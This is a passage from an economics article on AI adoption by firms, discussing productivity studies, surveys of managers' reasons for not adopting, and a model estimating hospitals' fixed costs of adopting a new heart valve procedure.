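Nam's Korean data do not show the rise at the end of the J-curve. Firms that used AI had about 14% higher labour productivity than non-users of the same age and in the same industry, but the difference was close to zero after Nam accounted for size, equipment, exports, membership of a large business group, and intangible assets such as patents. According to Nam, the link between AI and productivity in nine OECD countries also shrank a great deal once researchers accounted for firms' other technology, and in an American study it became insignificant. However, a study of 5,851 German firms found a significant positive link.

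Nam then compared firms before and after they adopted AI, with other firms as a control group.

| Time since adoption | Estimated change in labour productivity | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of adoption | −2.5% | ±3 points |
| 1 year | +0.5% | ±4 points |
| 2 years | +1.0% | ±5 points |
| 3 years | −1.2% | ±5 points |
| 4 years or more | −3.9% | ±5 points |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, but they are too imprecise to contradict the American study, because a 2% dip in the first year is well within the margin of error. For firms that had adopted by 2017, Nam estimates a gain of 1.7% over six years, give or take 12 percentage points, so the true effect could be a gain of 10% or a loss. The results are still evidence that AI did not quickly bring large gains to the average adopter.

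Nam suggests that many Korean firms were only experimenting with AI. They spent more on research and started more new lines of business just after adopting it, but these increases faded within about three years. If the firms were experimenting, the survey counted many pilots as adoptions. Firms that only run pilots never pay the full cost of changing over, so they should not expect the full benefit or much of a dip.

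The more recent survey by Yotzov and colleagues is consistent with this, since nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Even a modest fixed cost would deter a firm that expects so little, though the firm could still sensibly pay for a few subscriptions.

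### Uncertainty and firms' plans

There is less evidence on whether uncertainty makes firms wait for AI. If managers often wait for more information, some firms should adopt AI later than planned. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported on by TechInformed, used the Census survey to compare firms' plans with what they did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

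The 2023 shortfall might mean that firms postponed projects while they learned about a very new technology, or equally that they were too optimistic about how quickly they could start. The later figures show little sign of a similar shortfall. In surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and use had passed 24% by October.

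Neither result measures the option value of waiting, because firms that are waiting may report no plans to adopt. The totals could also match if some firms dropped their plans while others adopted without having planned to. To test the theory properly, economists would need to measure how uncertain each firm's benefit was and show that, among firms with similar expected benefits, those with more uncertainty adopted later. They would also need to know that the uncertainty was likely to shrink soon.

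### The reasons managers give

In a survey, McElheran and colleagues asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. The shares giving each answer add up to about 100%, so each manager seems to have given one main reason.

| Main reason | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| No application or business use | 28% |
| Lack of AI expertise | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% |
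| Uncertain regulations or standards | 1% |
| No barrier | 6% |

Cost is the most common answer, which fits the fixed-cost account. But "cost" could mean the price of changing over, yearly fees, trouble raising the money or a benefit that is too small. For example, the insurer with 80,000 claims a year, whose benefit falls just short of what it needs, would probably say that the AI system costs too much.

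The 28% of firms that see no use for AI count against the claim that firms choose only when to adopt. Some will never need it, but others may not know what it can do. A manager who has never seen software inspect a weld, for example, may not think of it as an application. The survey does not separate the two groups.

A shortage of skills appears to have mattered little in these factories. Plants whose managers did not report a skills gap used only slightly more AI than the others. The technology a plant already had predicted AI use better. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that AI use went with cloud computing and predictive analytics (statistical forecasting from past data), but not with older computers on the premises. Earlier productivity did not predict AI use. These results are consistent with K differing between firms, because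 a plant with its data already in the cloud has less left to pay for. They could also arise because some managers like new technology in general and buy cloud computing, analytics and AI alike.

The table has no separate answer for finance. Plants with more equipment and buildings used more AI, and Nam suspects that financially stronger Korean firms both invest more and adopt AI more often. Such firms may find it easier to pay a fixed cost up front, so the effect of a fixed cost can depend on a firm's finances. A small firm might be unable to borrow the $2 million needed for a project worth $3 million.

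Regulation rarely appears in the survey answers. That is less surprising for factories in 2021 than it would be for banks or hospitals in 2026, and the survey came before generative AI was widely available. The answers are good evidence of why manufacturers did not install machine vision, but weaker evidence of why an insurer today might not use AI agents.

### Working out the cost from the date

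Economists may be able to estimate K from managers' decisions, although they can't get a figure from managers' answers. If a firm goes ahead with a project that would bring it $8 million, the project probably costs less than $8 million. If another firm turns down an equally valuable project, that project probably costs more than $8 million. With data on enough firms and dates, economists can estimate the costs that make the observed decisions most likely.

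*Paying for Progress* (El Amrani and Evdokimova, 30 November 2026) studies hospitals' adoption of heart valve replacement through a thin tube instead of by open-heart surgery. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began covering the procedure in fiscal year 2012. For three years it paid hospitals about the same as for surgery, although the new procedure cost them more. More than two-fifths of the hospitals that chose to adopt it still did so in those years.

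To find out why, El Amrani and Evdokimova first estimated how many patients a hospital gained by offering the procedure. They used records of 2.7 million patient-years to measure how much further people travelled to reach a hospital that had it. In 2012, offering the procedure raised the number of valve patients at an adopting hospital from 42 to 63 a year, and most of the additional patients were expected to have ordinary surgery. They then combined patient numbers with payments and costs to calculate the value of adopting in each year. Finally, they looked for the fixed costs that best explain when each of 848 hospitals adopted, or why it did not, given that 521 had adopted by 2019.

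The median cost was $6.5 million for hospitals that adopted and $11 million for those that never did. The figure for adopters is plausible, since industry estimates put the cost of a programme at about $1 million and the special operating room it needs at $3 million to $5 million. We would expect the higher figure for hospitals that never adopted if fixed costs delay adoption.

El Amrani and Evdokimova also simulated bringing Medicare's higher payment forward by two years, which would have cost $95 million and added 0.9 adopting hospitals, because most of the money would have gone to hospitals that were adopting anyway. One-time payments to hospitals that seemed unlikely to adopt would have added between 24 and 54, at $7 million to $10 million each. In the model, helping with the fixed cost adds far more adopters per dollar than raising the payment for each patient.

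Competition also had a large effect on when hospitals adopted. If programmes had not attracted patients, adopting would have been worth nine-tenths less, and half as many hospitals would have adopted before the payment rose. Rivals also made it costly for a hospital to delay for long. By 2019, the average adopter treated 67 valve patients a year and would have kept only 18 of them without a programme.

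The model estimates a hospital's cost as the amount that would explain its decision, given its profits from traditional Medicare patients. If the hospital also earned money from privately insured patients, the estimate is too low. For 59 of the 521 adopters, it is below zero. Outside the smallest third of hospitals, the estimated cost falls by about $7 million with each standard deviation increase in size. Equipment costs would be unlikely to fall this way, so large hospitals probably had other gains from the programme or already owned some of what it required. The paper gives no standard errors for these costs.

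The model also assumes that hospitals knew the future, so waiting has no option value. A hospital may have faced a cost of $5 million but held out for benefits of $9.5 million because it was unsure how many patients would come. The model would tend to overestimate that hospital's cost by a lot. Some of the gap between $6.5 million and $11 million could therefore be due to caution.

Lashkari and colleagues measure the cost of training an AI model and calculate which firms should adopt, whereas El Amrani and Evdokimova start from the adoption dates and calculate the cost. McElheran and colleagues could not have used the hospital method, because they do not know the year each plant adopted. Nam knows the year for Korean firms that started after 2017. But the method also requires an estimate of what each firm gained, or would have gained, from AI, and Nam could not detect a productivity gain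 even on average. Medicare's records show every patient a hospital treated and what it was paid. To estimate K for insurers, an economist would need similar data, such as the number of claims each company settled, the staff time those claims took and the month its AI system went live.
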